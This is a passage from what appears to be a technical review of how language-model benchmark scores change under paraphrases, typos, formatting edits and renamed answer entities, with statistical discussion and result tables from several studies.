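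Adding more questions doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from using a single wording. Messing simulated this with data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. He had LLMs judge the answers instead, and calculated 95% intervals from one judge and one prompt. With 2,000 comparisons, the intervals contained the average over all judges and prompts only 78% of the time, because the extra data had narrowed them around the result for that one setup.

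### Pairing the original and altered tests

The original and altered tests must contain the same questions. Otherwise, a lower score on the altered test may only mean that it was harder. Tighidet and colleagues criticize CofCa, an earlier benchmark, for using different passages and questions for its real and invented material. They argue that this difference could explain the whole reported gap between the two.

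Pairing also makes the estimate more precise, provided that the analysis uses the difference on each question. For n independent questions with original scores A and altered scores B, the variance of the average difference is:

[Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)] / n

The covariance is positive when the same questions are hard in both versions, as expected for a single model, and it cancels much of the variation in difficulty.

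Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right in their original form and 870 after an alteration, a drop of 3 points. If the two tests used unrelated questions, the 95% margin of error would be 2.8 points, so the drop would be barely distinguishable from chance. If they used the same questions, and 50 answers went from right to wrong while 20 went from wrong to right, the variance of the difference per question would be 0.05 + 0.02 − 0.03², or 0.069, and the margin would shrink to 1.6 points.

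Averaging several runs per question lets a paired test detect smaller differences between models. Wang estimates that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models with about 50% accuracy must differ by 11 percentage points for an unpaired test to detect the difference. A paired test can detect a difference of 8 points, or 2–4 points with averaged runs.

Researchers need to keep the result for every question, because they can't calculate a paired margin from the two overall scores alone. Software such as *evalci* (2026) can then do the paired and clustered calculations. Researchers also need these results to decide whether one model is more robust than another. For example, Claude's gap on MemoReason is 2 points larger than Llama's. To judge whether that difference is more than chance, researchers need an interval for the difference between the two gaps, calculated question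 by question and resampled by document.

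## Paraphrases, typos and formatting changes in tests of large language models

People ask the same question in many ways, but a benchmark normally contains only one wording of each. Researchers need many paraphrases to test whether a score holds for other wordings. Jia and Liang had no reliable way to generate them, but machine translation soon provided one.

### Early paraphrase generators

In *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) generated paraphrases by translating English sentences into French and Portuguese and back. They tried these on a model until one changed the model's answer, then looked for simple replacement rules that caused many such failures. Adding a second question mark made a reading model fail on 3% of questions. For example, its answer changed from 1,230 km to "more than 1,050,000" when "How long is the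 Rhine?" became "How long is the Rhine??". Four other rules, one of which only changed "color" to "colour", altered more than 10% of the predictions of a model that answers questions about images.

Back-translation tends to keep a sentence's structure. In *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks* (2018), Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues trained a network to rewrite sentences to fit a given grammatical template. It turned "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" into "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure", and a sentiment classifier that had labelled the original correctly got the paraphrase wrong. The researchers generated up to ten paraphrases of each film-review sentence. For 41.8% of the sentences, at least one paraphrase turned a right answer into a wrong one, compared with 20.2% for back-translation. But crowd workers gave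 the original label to only 77% of the adversarial paraphrases they checked.

Gan and Ng (2019), in *Improving the Robustness of Question Answering Systems to Question Paraphrasing*, tested models on two sets of reworded SQuAD questions. One set stayed very close to the original wording, to test for oversensitivity. The other used words that appear near a wrong answer in the passage, which should mislead a model that relies on matching words. Both sets significantly lowered the scores of several leading models.

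LLMs now do most of the rewriting. *perturber* (2026) describes a service that can reword a text, make it more formal or casual, translate it into another language and back, or add typos. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) argues that most paraphrasing methods are designed to produce faithful and varied wordings, not to find the ones that expose factual mistakes, and develops a generator to find them.

### What Brittlebench tests

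Brittlebench, the benchmark from which Romanou and colleagues calculate their brittleness score, combines 15 kinds of edit in four groups:

- Word-level changes are typos, dropped stop words, merged words, split words, spaces around punctuation, and runs of extra spaces.
- Prompt padding puts five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end of the prompt.
- Prompt augmentation adds a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase.
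- Paraphrasing has GPT-4o rewrite the question with different vocabulary, with different syntax, or freely.

The main experiments use six multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, ARC (school science), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MathQA (word problems), LogiQA (logic) and GPQA (graduate-level science). The models are Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and six Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with downloadable weights.

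GPT-5 judged 2,400 cases covering the four kinds of edit most likely to do harm (typos, dropped stop words, merged words and split words). It found that five had lost some crucial information, which gives the reported 99.8% that kept all of it. GPT-5 agreed with human experts on 94% of the cases they also labelled. The failures involved phrases such as "greater than", where a small change can alter the logic. Three annotators rated the quality of the paraphrases from 1 to 5, and about 98% of their ratings were 4 or 5.

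The edits may keep the answer findable, but some change the text heavily. By default, each word has a 50% chance of getting a typo, which is far more often than most people make typos.

### How much the edits cost

The table shows each model's original accuracy and, for each group, the drop in percentage points under the worst edit. Romanou and colleagues averaged these results over the six benchmarks.

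| Model | Original accuracy | Word-level changes | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0% | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5% | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.5% | 8.50 | 16.47 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.7% | 9.27 | 7.17 | 0.79 | 1.18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
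| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7% | 7.08 | 10.51 | 5.31 | none |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | none |

Each figure is the drop from a model's worst edit, so two figures in the same column may come from different edits. Claude's 6.49-point drop came from runs of extra spaces, while GPT-5's 9.32-point drop came from typos, which lowered Claude's score by 4.28 points. Over all six word-level edits, the average drop is 3.2 points for Claude and 5.5 for GPT-5. It is uncertain whether GPT-5 is more sensitive than Claude, because the 95% intervals for their worst word-level drops overlap widely (4.2–10.1 points for Claude and 4.1–17.2 for GPT-5).

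Padding hurt the open models most, and quotation marks were usually the most harmful kind. They lowered Qwen3 8B's score by 16.5 points, while spaces in the same positions did not lower it.

GPT-5 lost 5.66 points on paraphrases, but it also lost between 3.5 and 4.9 points under nine other edits that have little in common, from a space beside a punctuation mark to an added persona. Losses this similar might have a common cause, such as a difference in settings between runs, rather than sensitivity to each edit. GPT-5 also did worse on the original questions than Qwen3 4B, a very small model, so these results are a poor guide to how GPT-5 performs with its normal reasoning.

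More edits generally lowered accuracy further. The accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B fell fairly steadily as the number of typos grew, but even many extra spaces and line breaks at the ends of the prompt had little effect. Applying two edits in a row to MMLU questions lowered Qwen3 8B's accuracy by up to about 45%, and the size of the loss depended on which edit came first.

Typos don't always lower scores. *LANTERN* (2026) reports no clear trend on GPQA for a group of small open models, and attributes this to the difficulty of the questions. Small models may also score close to chance on GPQA, which would leave little room for typos to lower their scores.

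### Code and arithmetic

The largest drops in Brittlebench are on HumanEval, where models write programs. Word-level changes lowered Qwen3 32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 47.6% to 1.8%. The models copied the errors into their code, writing "numbe r" where the program needed "number", so the code no longer ran. These failures don't show that the models misunderstood the task.

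On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, padding lowered Qwen3 32B from 65.1% to 20.5% but lowered Llama 3.3 70B by only 4.5 points. Augmented prompts raised Llama's score by 11.8 points. The starting scores are suspiciously low, since Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured 94.2% for Qwen3 32B on a sample of GSM8K in *Same Question, Different Answers*. Brittlebench's prompts or scoring software may therefore have caused many of the errors on the unedited questions, and padding may have made that problem worse instead of making the arithmetic harder.

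### Paraphrased benchmarks

In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) tested 34 models on paraphrased questions. They had GPT-4o mini write five new versions of each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, leaving the answer options unchanged. Most models scored lower on the paraphrases. On MMLU, 28 models did worse, five stayed about the same and one improved. Average accuracy was roughly 0.59 on the original questions and 0.54 on the paraphrases, which suggests a typical loss of about five percentage points, although the two averages may not cover exactly the same questions.

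On average, models gave more than one answer to 15–30% of questions across the six wordings. Among models with more than 15 billion parameters, the more consistent ones tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.79), but among smaller models they tended to be less accurate (−0.51). Six of the smaller models had almost identical scores of about 24%, which suggests that they chose the same option number every time.

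These paraphrases may not be valid, because nobody checked them by hand. Lunardi and colleagues argue that they must be sound because models gave more distinct answers as the number of wordings grew. But this number can't fall when more wordings are added, however bad they are. They also note that the first and fifth paraphrases produced the same average accuracy, which would also happen if both were equally flawed. In addition, they instructed GPT-4o mini to complete any sentence fragment "in a natural way". This is risky in a benchmark such as HellaSwag, where the tested model must choose the right continuation.

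Faghih and colleagues chose their paraphrases more carefully. They tested 13 models on questions with free-form answers and used GPT-4.1-mini to paraphrase the questions. They kept a paraphrase only if its words differed enough from the original, GPT-4.1-mini judged that the meaning was the same, and a natural language inference (NLI) model found that each version entailed the other. The table gives some of their results. An answer counts as unstable if the model's result, such as right or wrong, differs between wordings of the same question.

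| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy on original wording | Average over all wordings | Questions with unstable results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | GSM8K | 94.0% | 89.7% | 15.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | GSM8K | 94.2% | 88.9% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 77.8% | 71.4% | 34.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 73.7% | 21.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | TruthfulQA | 16.9% | 18.3% | 39.2% |

Gains and losses in accuracy largely cancel out. When the researchers took the most common result over all wordings of each TruthfulQA question, Qwen3 1.7B had the same accuracy as on the original wording, yet the result differed on 23% of questions. The two factual benchmarks have a third category for declining to answer, so not every change is between right and wrong. On SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts, Qwen3 1.7B was unstable on 47% of questions but got only 1% right, so it must mostly have switched between a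 wrong answer and no answer.

Faghih and colleagues found many questions that models got wrong in the original wording and right in another. Such gains, alongside losses, also count against memorisation as a simple explanation. A model that had only memorised the original questions would lose points on paraphrases but rarely gain any.

Even these paraphrases contain errors. Human annotators judged about 1,250 pairs and agreed that both versions asked exactly the same thing for 92.4% of pairs on GSM8K and up to 98.0% on TruthfulQA. GSM8K questions had about 8.4 paraphrases each, so if errors occurred independently, the chance that a question had at least one doubtful paraphrase would be 1 − 0.924^8.4, or nearly half. Such errors could account for much of the instability in strong models and help explain why every model lost a similar 3–6 points on GSM8K, whether it started at 63% or 95%.

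When GPT-5 also had to approve each paraphrase, agreement with the annotators rose to about 97.7%. Under this stricter filter, the share of GSM8K questions on which the original result differed from the most common one fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini. For Llama 3 8B it barely changed, from 13.7% to 13.1%. Weak models therefore do seem sensitive to wording, but a good part of the apparent sensitivity of strong models came from faulty paraphrases.

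### Why rankings both change and survive

Lunardi and colleagues conclude that paraphrasing largely preserves the ranking of models, while Romanou and colleagues report that a single edit changes the relative ranking of their six open models in 63% of cases. The two studies measure different things, so both findings can be true.

Kendall's τ, which the first study uses, compares every pair of models. It is 1 if all pairs keep their order and −1 if all of them reverse:

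τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reverse order) / all pairs

The study found values of τ above 0.9. With 34 models there are 561 pairs, so even at τ = 0.9 about 28 of them have switched order. Brittlebench's 63% includes every ranking in which any model moved, and by that standard nearly any ranking of 34 models would change.

Brittlebench also reports Spearman's correlation, which depends on how far each model moves in the ranking. With six models, one swap between neighbours gives 0.94 and two separate swaps give 0.89. The average for the three kinds of paraphrase was 0.84–0.89 when the prompt contained no worked examples, so a typical paraphrase reordered a few closely ranked models. Quotation marks and line breaks changed the ranking more, with averages of 0.67 and 0.63.

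How much paraphrasing changes a ranking also depends on which models are compared. The 34 models had average scores from 24% to 87%, and no paraphrase will move a model that guesses above one that is usually right. In Brittlebench, the three Qwen models are within six points of each other and the two 70-billion-parameter Llamas are within two. Some swaps between models this close would happen by chance. Paraphrasing a test can therefore easily reorder similar models, but it is unlikely to change which models are strong and which are weak.

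Rewording the instructions can also change how models rank against each other. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Mizrahi and colleagues that found this across 20 models and 39 tasks. It also cites a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, an older model.

### Do LLM-written paraphrases make questions easier?

Paraphrases did little harm in Brittlebench and raised the scores of two models, Llama 3.1 8B by 1.8–3.2 points and Llama 3.1 70B by 1.9–2.4. Romanou and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's paraphrases may have made the questions easier by standardising their language, or that models may do better on text written by a model. If so, a test with LLM-written paraphrases would understate how much people's own wordings hurt performance.

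Other results fit this less well. The two studies of paraphrased benchmarks also used OpenAI models to write the paraphrases, and most scores fell. GPT-4.1-mini had no obvious advantage on its own paraphrases, since it lost 5.3 points on GSM8K, about as much as the other models.

The quality of the model writing the paraphrases probably matters more. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, Navarro Carranza (2025) had two seven-billion-parameter models, Mistral and Qwen2.5, paraphrase ARC questions for each other. Accuracy fell by 6–10 points, far more than GPT-4o's paraphrases lowered any open model's accuracy in Brittlebench. But small models paraphrase poorly, and an inspection found paraphrases that had added or left out information. The automatic checks couldn't catch this because they covered only length and whether the text had changed.

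Generating paraphrases with several models would show whether a result depends on one model's style. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) did this for paraphrased answer options, replacing Claude with Gemini 3.5 Pro and GPT-5, and got the same pattern with all three. This doesn't show whether LLM wording is easier than human wording, which would require comparing both on the same questions. The nearest evidence is a study by Sun and colleagues, cited in the Brittlebench paper, in which human-written paraphrases of instructions consistently lowered performance.

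### Reasoning and other strategies

Step-by-step reasoning raises a model's accuracy more than it reduces its sensitivity to small edits. Romanou and colleagues tested this on Claude Opus 4.5 with typos, dropped stop words and extra spaces. The edits lowered accuracy from 93.0% to 90.6% with reasoning (a loss of 2.38 points) and from 92.0% to 89.2% without it (a loss of 2.79 points).

Both losses are smaller than in the main results, where the same three edits lowered Claude's score by 5.1 points on average. The reasoning experiment left out questions for which the software couldn't extract an answer, so some of the loss in the main results may come from unreadable replies instead of wrong answers. The two calculations may also weight the benchmarks differently.

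The researchers propose that reasoning helps only while the edits leave the reasoning intact. GPT-5 rated Claude's reasoning about two points lower out of 100 on edited questions, and better-rated reasoning was more often correct. This is weak support because GPT-5 could see the correct answer when rating.

Results elsewhere are mixed:

- Faghih and colleagues compared six sizes of Qwen3 with and without long reasoning. Larger models and reasoning both improved consistency, but many results still changed with the wording.
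- Lunardi and colleagues had models reason five times and take a majority vote. Accuracy usually rose by less than 3%, and consistency fell by about 7%.
- *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that reasoning raised GPT-4o from 42% to 90% on 100 clean GSM8K problems, but that typos made by swapping letters brought it back down to 70%.

Worked examples in the prompt don't reliably protect models against altered text. When they were added in Brittlebench, Llama 3.3 70B's worst loss from padding fell from 6.7 to 4.2 points, but Qwen3 32B's loss from typos rose from 7.5 to 18.3.

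Another approach is to let the model paraphrase the question before answering it. Faghih and colleagues found that this helped six of seven models answer more questions correctly on part of SimpleQA. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2% because it declined to answer much less often. For GPT-3.5, the method is therefore a poor choice where a wrong answer is worse than none. Combining many separate answers can make the output steadier, but according to *The Wording Effect* (2026) it multiplies the cost by 5 to 40.

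### Newer models

Newer models have replaced Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, as well as the older GPT, Llama and Qwen models in these studies. If the trend within the Qwen3 family continues, the newer models should be less sensitive to wording. Faulty paraphrases would then cause a larger share of the remaining errors, and tests would need to check paraphrases more strictly to measure anything else.

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) examines how LLMs choose between helping a living being first and dealing with an object first. Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrote 285 dilemmas for the study. GPT-5.6 Terra and GLM 5.3 Flash judged each rewrite separately, and it was excluded if either model rejected it. On the remaining 262, four models showed no statistically reliable change in how often they put the living being first. The test did not measure whether their answers were correct.

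## Renaming the answer in a passage: results for fine-tuned reading models

Paraphrases and typos don't change the names in a text, so a model can still use what it learned in training about the people and places involved. For example, if a passage credits the novel *The Eagle Has Landed* to Jack Higgins, a model may get the answer "Jack Higgins" from the passage or from memory. When the name in the passage is changed to Carl Jennings, the model can't get the new answer from memory.

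### Early name-swap studies

Studies from 2020 disagreed about how much names matter to reading models. Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord (2020), in *You are grounded!*, wrote 26 short reading questions about two people, filled in pairs of first names of the same gender, and then swapped the two names. A model that reads the text should still pick the person in the same role. After fine-tuning on SQuAD, RoBERTa, a version of BERT pretrained for longer on more text, switched to the person in the other role 15.7% of the time in its smaller size and 9.8% in its larger one. The larger model's rate was highest for the name "Hillary", at 34.6%. Pretrained models associate some first names with famous people. Given only the word "Donald", the text generator GPT2-XL put a 70.8% probability on "Trump" coming next.

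Balasubramanian, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *What's in a Name?*, found that changing people's names had almost no effect on SQuAD results. They took questions that mention a person and replaced the name in both the question and the passage, trying ten new names for each. BERT's F1 went from 82.0 to 81.9. The same kind of change badly disrupted coreference resolution, the task of working out which expressions refer to the same person. With 50 replacement names per document, BERT's output stayed the same across all the names for only 13% of documents. In one transcript, changing "Arianna Huffington" to "Sydnie Rabaut" made the model lose every link between her name and the words "you" and "I".

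Unfamiliar names can also be hard to recognise as names. In *Entity-Switched Datasets*, Agarwal, Yang and colleagues (2020) replaced the names in a test of name recognition with names from different countries. BERT did worst on names from Ethiopia, Nigeria and the Philippines, but still found more than 84% of the names from every country. In *RockNER*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2021) built a similar test by replacing names with others of the same kind.

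In the SQuAD experiment, the renamed person appeared in the question, so the model only had to match one copy of the name with another. Yan and colleagues renamed the answer, which the model has to pick out of the passage by itself, and found much larger effects on some datasets.

### One passage in four steps

*TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017), a dataset of quiz questions, gives the example "Who wrote the novel The Eagle Has Landed?" with the sentence "The Eagle Has Landed is a book by British writer Jack Higgins". The renaming program would change it as shown below, with new names invented for illustration.

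1. It finds the answer entity. Name-recognition software labels "Jack Higgins" as a person. The test keeps only questions whose answer contains a person, an organisation or a place, where "place" means a country, state or city.
2. It marks the parts that it can replace. "Jack" is a first name and "Higgins" a last name, and another program guesses that the person is male. Names of more than two words drop out.
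3. It samples a new name of the same kind, such as "Carl Jennings". Matching the gender keeps pronouns like "he" correct.
4. It replaces the old name everywhere. The sentence now credits Carl Jennings, a later "Higgins" becomes "Jennings", and the accepted answer is "Carl Jennings".

The program follows the same steps for place names, using a database of countries, states and cities to identify them. Organisation names are harder because they often contain ordinary words that describe what the organisation does. In these names, the program replaces only place names, words that are nearly always proper nouns, and words too rare to appear in a standard collection of annotated text. For example, "Kellmar Shoes of Ohio" might become "Dorvane Shoes of Utah", which still describes a shoe company.

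Yan and colleagues took the new names from three sources:

- Names from the same test set are the answers to other questions. They look like the names the model has trained on, and many belong to real people or places.
- Database names are real but mostly unfamiliar. For people, the program combines first and last names from US government statistics at random.
- Random strings have the same length and capitalisation as the original, so "Jack Higgins" might become "Uqlc Mzrtobw". They are an extreme case, meant to stand in for names from languages that the model has hardly seen.

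The program replaces the name in the passage and the accepted answer, but apparently not in the question. This is usually harmless, because questions seldom contain their own answers. But if a question asks for the wife of Barack Obama and the program changes "Michelle Obama" to "Carla Jennings", the passage will also call her husband "Barack Jennings", while the question still asks about Obama.

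### What the manual check covered

An earlier version of the paper, which renamed only people, reports a check of 30 examples from each of four datasets. Annotators marked every mention of the person, and the researchers compared these with the mentions the program had found. Between 92.5% and 97.8% of the program's matches were correct, and it found between 94.1% and 100% of the true mentions. The lowest share was on TriviaQA, where the program missed about one mention in 17 and left the old name in place.

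In the published version, Yan and colleagues checked 30 cases for each entity type. A case passed the second step if the program had marked all the right parts of the answer and given each the right type. It passed the fourth step if the program had found every mention of those parts in the passage. They did not check the sampled names, because they trusted the databases and because random strings have no correct form.

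Thirty cases are enough to detect a program that often fails, but not to measure a small error rate. A program that makes errors in 10% of passages would show none in 30 cases about 4% of the time. More importantly, the annotators checked the replacements without answering the renamed questions, so they could confirm that "Higgins" had become "Jennings" everywhere, but not that a reader could still work out the answer.

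Replacement errors are unlikely to explain the differences between the three name sources, because the program marks the same parts of the text whichever source it uses.

### How far the scores fell

The datasets come from a competition that Fisch, Talmor and colleagues (2019) describe in *MRQA 2019 Shared Task*. The organisers converted 18 reading datasets to a single format, and Yan and colleagues used five of them. Lengths are in tokens (words and punctuation marks).

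| Dataset | Source of the questions | Passages | Average length | Who matched answers to passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Crowd workers | Wikipedia | 137 | People |
| Natural Questions | Google searches | Wikipedia | 153 | People |
| HotpotQA | Crowd workers | Wikipedia | 232 | People |
| SearchQA | The quiz show *Jeopardy!* | Web snippets | 749 | A program |
| TriviaQA | Quiz websites | Web snippets | 784 | A program |

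The researchers fine-tuned a separate model on each dataset's original text and changed only the test questions. On SQuAD, BERT's exact match (EM) was 81.2% with the original names, 78.8% with names from a database and 76.9% with random strings. On TriviaQA, it was 73.4%, 50.4% and 25.4%. These figures combine results for people, organisations and places.

The earlier version of the paper gives BERT's results for people's names alone, on every dataset except HotpotQA. Each figure is an average over ten new names per question and three fine-tuning runs.

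| Dataset | Original | Names from the same test set | US names | Chinese names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 84.0 | 82.6 | 82.8 | 80.5 | 81.1 |
| Natural Questions | 72.6 | 71.5 | 71.3 | 69.1 | 68.3 |
| SearchQA | 71.1 | 60.6 | 57.5 | 51.3 | 26.3 |
| TriviaQA | 73.5 | 63.6 | 55.0 | 50.2 | 28.1 |

BERT lost at most 4.3 points on SQuAD and Natural Questions, but around 45 points on the other two datasets when names were replaced with random strings. HotpotQA belongs with SQuAD and Natural Questions, since the published paper describes models trained on the human-labeled datasets as relatively robust.

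Average accuracy understates how often at least one name makes the model fail. On TriviaQA, BERT answered 55.0% of questions correctly on average across ten US names, but only 24.4% correctly with all ten. On SQuAD, the figures were 82.8% and 73.8%, so at least about 9% of questions were answered correctly with some names and incorrectly with others. BERT always gives the same answer to the same text, so these differences come from the names and not from chance.

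### Lost knowledge and unfamiliar names

Changing a name can lower a model's performance in two ways. The model can no longer use information it learned about the old entity, such as that Michelle Obama is the wife of Barack Obama. It also loses clues in the name itself, such as that it looks like a man's name or like the names that are usually answers in this dataset.

Yan and colleagues used the three name sources to separate these effects. Names from the same test set remove knowledge about the original entity but keep most of the clues, because they are typical answers. Database names remove more of the clues, and random strings remove still more. The table shows results on TriviaQA for the mixture of entity types.

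| Model | Original | Names from the same test set | Database names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 73.4 | 59.0 | 50.4 | 25.4 |
| RoBERTa | 78.6 | 67.8 | 60.5 | 35.6 |
| SpanBERT | 79.1 | 68.3 | 63.1 | 51.9 |

By this calculation, BERT lost 14.4 points when it could no longer use its prior knowledge and another 33.6 as the names became less familiar. RoBERTa and SpanBERT each lost 10.8 points in the first step, but RoBERTa then lost another 32.2 and SpanBERT only 16.4. SpanBERT's advantage therefore comes almost entirely from handling unfamiliar names better.

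The difference probably comes from pretraining. BERT was trained to predict individual hidden tokens, which may be fragments of words. SpanBERT was trained to predict whole runs of hidden tokens, partly from the tokens on either side. Extractive reading requires a model to find where a run of words begins and ends, and SpanBERT's training on runs may make it rely less on what the words are.

The split between knowledge and clues is only approximate. Replacement names from the same test set often belong to famous people, so an altered passage might credit *The Eagle Has Landed* to Winston Churchill. The model's knowledge of the new name can then mislead it, so some of the first 10.8 points may reflect a clash with the new name rather than the loss of the old one.

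Unfamiliarity also can't fully explain the later losses. With database names, 94% of the tokens in SQuAD's answers had never appeared in an answer during fine-tuning, compared with 93% for TriviaQA, yet BERT lost 2.4 points on SQuAD and 23.0 on TriviaQA. Unfamiliar names seem to cause large losses only when something about the dataset has led the model to depend on familiar ones.

### Places, larger models and names from other countries

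Renaming places hurt the models' performance more than renaming people or organisations, which had similar effects. Yan and colleagues think the models were trained on too little variety in place names. TriviaQA's training set contains 54,000 names of people and 40,000 of organisations, but only 12,000 of places.

They also trained a name-recognition program on SQuAD's passages and had it find the answers. It recognised 84.4% of the original places, 43.2% of those from the database and 27.6% of the random strings. The corresponding figures for people were 75.6%, 58.0% and 60.0%. If the program doesn't recognise a city as a place, a reading model may have similar difficulty accepting it as the answer to a question that begins "In which city".

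Larger models scored higher than smaller ones with every kind of name, but their scores fell by about as much when the names changed. On TriviaQA with database names, the larger BERT lost 23.7 points and the smaller lost 23.0. The losses were 19.7 and 18.1 for RoBERTa, and 15.9 and 16.0 for SpanBERT. The larger models were generally about three times the size of the smaller ones, a narrow range compared with later models.

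The researchers then compared people's names from several countries and languages, written in the Latin alphabet. These are EM scores on TriviaQA.

| Origin of the names | BERT | RoBERTa | SpanBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 54.6 | 66.1 | 69.1 |
| French | 56.1 | 66.0 | 68.8 |
| India | 51.9 | 63.9 | 68.0 |
| Arabic | 48.8 | 61.8 | 66.2 |
| China | 44.8 | 63.0 | 65.2 |

BERT did 9.8 points worse with Chinese names than with US ones, and SpanBERT did 3.9 points worse. The order of difficulty varied by model, and RoBERTa did worse with Arabic names than with Chinese ones. A system with this fault would answer questions about some people less accurately than the same questions about others, even if only the names in the passages differed.

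Among US first names, neither popularity nor association with one gender made a clear difference. SpanBERT scored 73.0% on popular names and 72.7% on unpopular ones. Balasubramanian and colleagues also had trouble explaining which names cause errors. In their test of whether two sentences are paraphrases, results were better for Goldman, which appeared in only four training examples, than for Microsoft, which appeared in more than 30.

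### Is distant supervision to blame?

The two datasets with large drops are the two built using distant supervision, which labels data automatically by assuming that a passage containing the answer string supports the answer. Joshi and colleagues give an example where this assumption fails. One TriviaQA question asks which 1961 commando film was inspired by the Dodecanese Campaign of the Second World War. A page might describe *The Guns of Navarone* as a 1961 war film by J. Lee Thompson but never mention the campaign, so it would contain the answer without supporting it.

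Yan and colleagues propose that a model can't learn to find evidence from passages that contain none, but it can instead learn that "Jack Higgins" tends to be right when the question asks for an author and the passage contains his name. It can also use what it learned about Higgins in pretraining. Both habits raise its score on the original test but fail once his name is changed. A model trained on SQuAD is less likely to develop them because SQuAD passages normally contain the evidence.

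This explanation fits the results, but the datasets also differ in other ways. SearchQA and TriviaQA have passages around five times as long as SQuAD's, so the model has more wrong names to choose from. Their text comes from web snippets rather than Wikipedia articles. Their questions come from quizzes, which tend to be about famous people and places that a pretrained model is likely to know.

The people who typed the Natural Questions queries into Google hadn't seen the passages, and neither had the quiz writers, but BERT lost only 1.3 points on Natural Questions with US names. So writing questions without seeing the passage isn't enough to cause a large drop.

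NewsQA, one of the competition's training datasets, would have been a useful addition because its passages average 599 tokens and people marked its answers. If a model trained on it kept its accuracy after renaming, passage length would be a less likely cause. A large drop would count against distant supervision as the main cause.

Distant supervision also affects the test questions, which is a more serious problem for interpreting the drop. Joshi and colleagues had a person try to answer 1,345 TriviaQA questions from web pages, and the pages contained the answer for 75.4% of them. For the remaining quarter, a model that got the original question right must have guessed or used outside knowledge. After renaming, a reader could be expected to find the new answer only by guessing. The share of questions whose passages lack the answer may be higher in the competition's version, which cuts passages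 off after 800 tokens.

If BERT had answered that entire quarter correctly before renaming and none of it afterwards, its score would have fallen by about 25 points. That is slightly more than the 23.0 points it lost with database names, but well short of the 48.0 points it lost with random strings. The assumption is extreme, since BERT got more than a quarter of all questions wrong even before renaming. Missing evidence in the test could therefore account for a good part of the loss with ordinary names, but not for the whole effect of renaming.

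Two experiments would separate the effects of bad training passages from those of bad test passages. Researchers could rename answers in only the 1,975 question and document pairs that Joshi's team verified by hand, or train a model on SQuAD and test it on TriviaQA with new names. If renaming lowered the SQuAD-trained model's score much less than that of a model trained on TriviaQA, the training data would be the more likely cause of the drop.

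### African names and the AfriSQuAD2 test

Siro and Ajayi (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models*, used a broader kind of renaming to test models on names from Africa. They started from SQuAD2.0, where about half the test questions have no answer in the passage and the model has to recognise this. In a sample of the most frequent cities and countries in the dataset, 90% were in Europe or the Americas.

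The program EntSwap finds the names of people, organisations, locations, cities, countries and nationalities, and replaces them with African ones from Wikidata, a public database of facts. It makes the same replacement in the passage, the question, the answer and the article's title. It uses only second and third names for people, because many African first names are English. The renamed test set is called AfriSQuAD2.

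The table gives EM scores for three models in two sizes. DeBERTa is a later relative of BERT.

| Model | Size | SQuAD2.0 | AfriSQuAD2 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Base | 75.57 | 74.42 | 1.15 |
| BERT | Large | 80.83 | 79.29 | 1.54 |
| RoBERTa | Base | 80.35 | 78.05 | 2.30 |
| RoBERTa | Large | 85.08 | 81.60 | 3.48 |
| DeBERTa | Base | 83.84 | 80.32 | 3.52 |
| DeBERTa | Large | 88.07 | 84.14 | 3.93 |

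The paper concludes that renaming affects large models less than base ones, but all three large models lost more accuracy. They were still more accurate than the base models after renaming, as in the TriviaQA results.

The large BERT's overall score fell by only 1.54 points, which makes it look like the most robust model here, but two larger changes partly cancelled out. Its score fell from 79.41% to 71.50% on questions with an answer and rose from 82.25% to 87.06% on questions without one, because the model had become more inclined to reply that there was no answer. The 7.9-point loss on answerable questions is therefore a much better measure of its difficulty with the new names than the overall loss.

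Faulty renaming could produce the same pattern. In a check of 50 passages, EntSwap replaced 96.4% of countries and 94.6% of cities correctly, but only 88.9% of people. If a person gets different new names in the question and the passage, the question no longer has an answer, and a model that correctly treats it as unanswerable is marked wrong. Siro and Ajayi acknowledge that errors in the data may have caused some of the drop.

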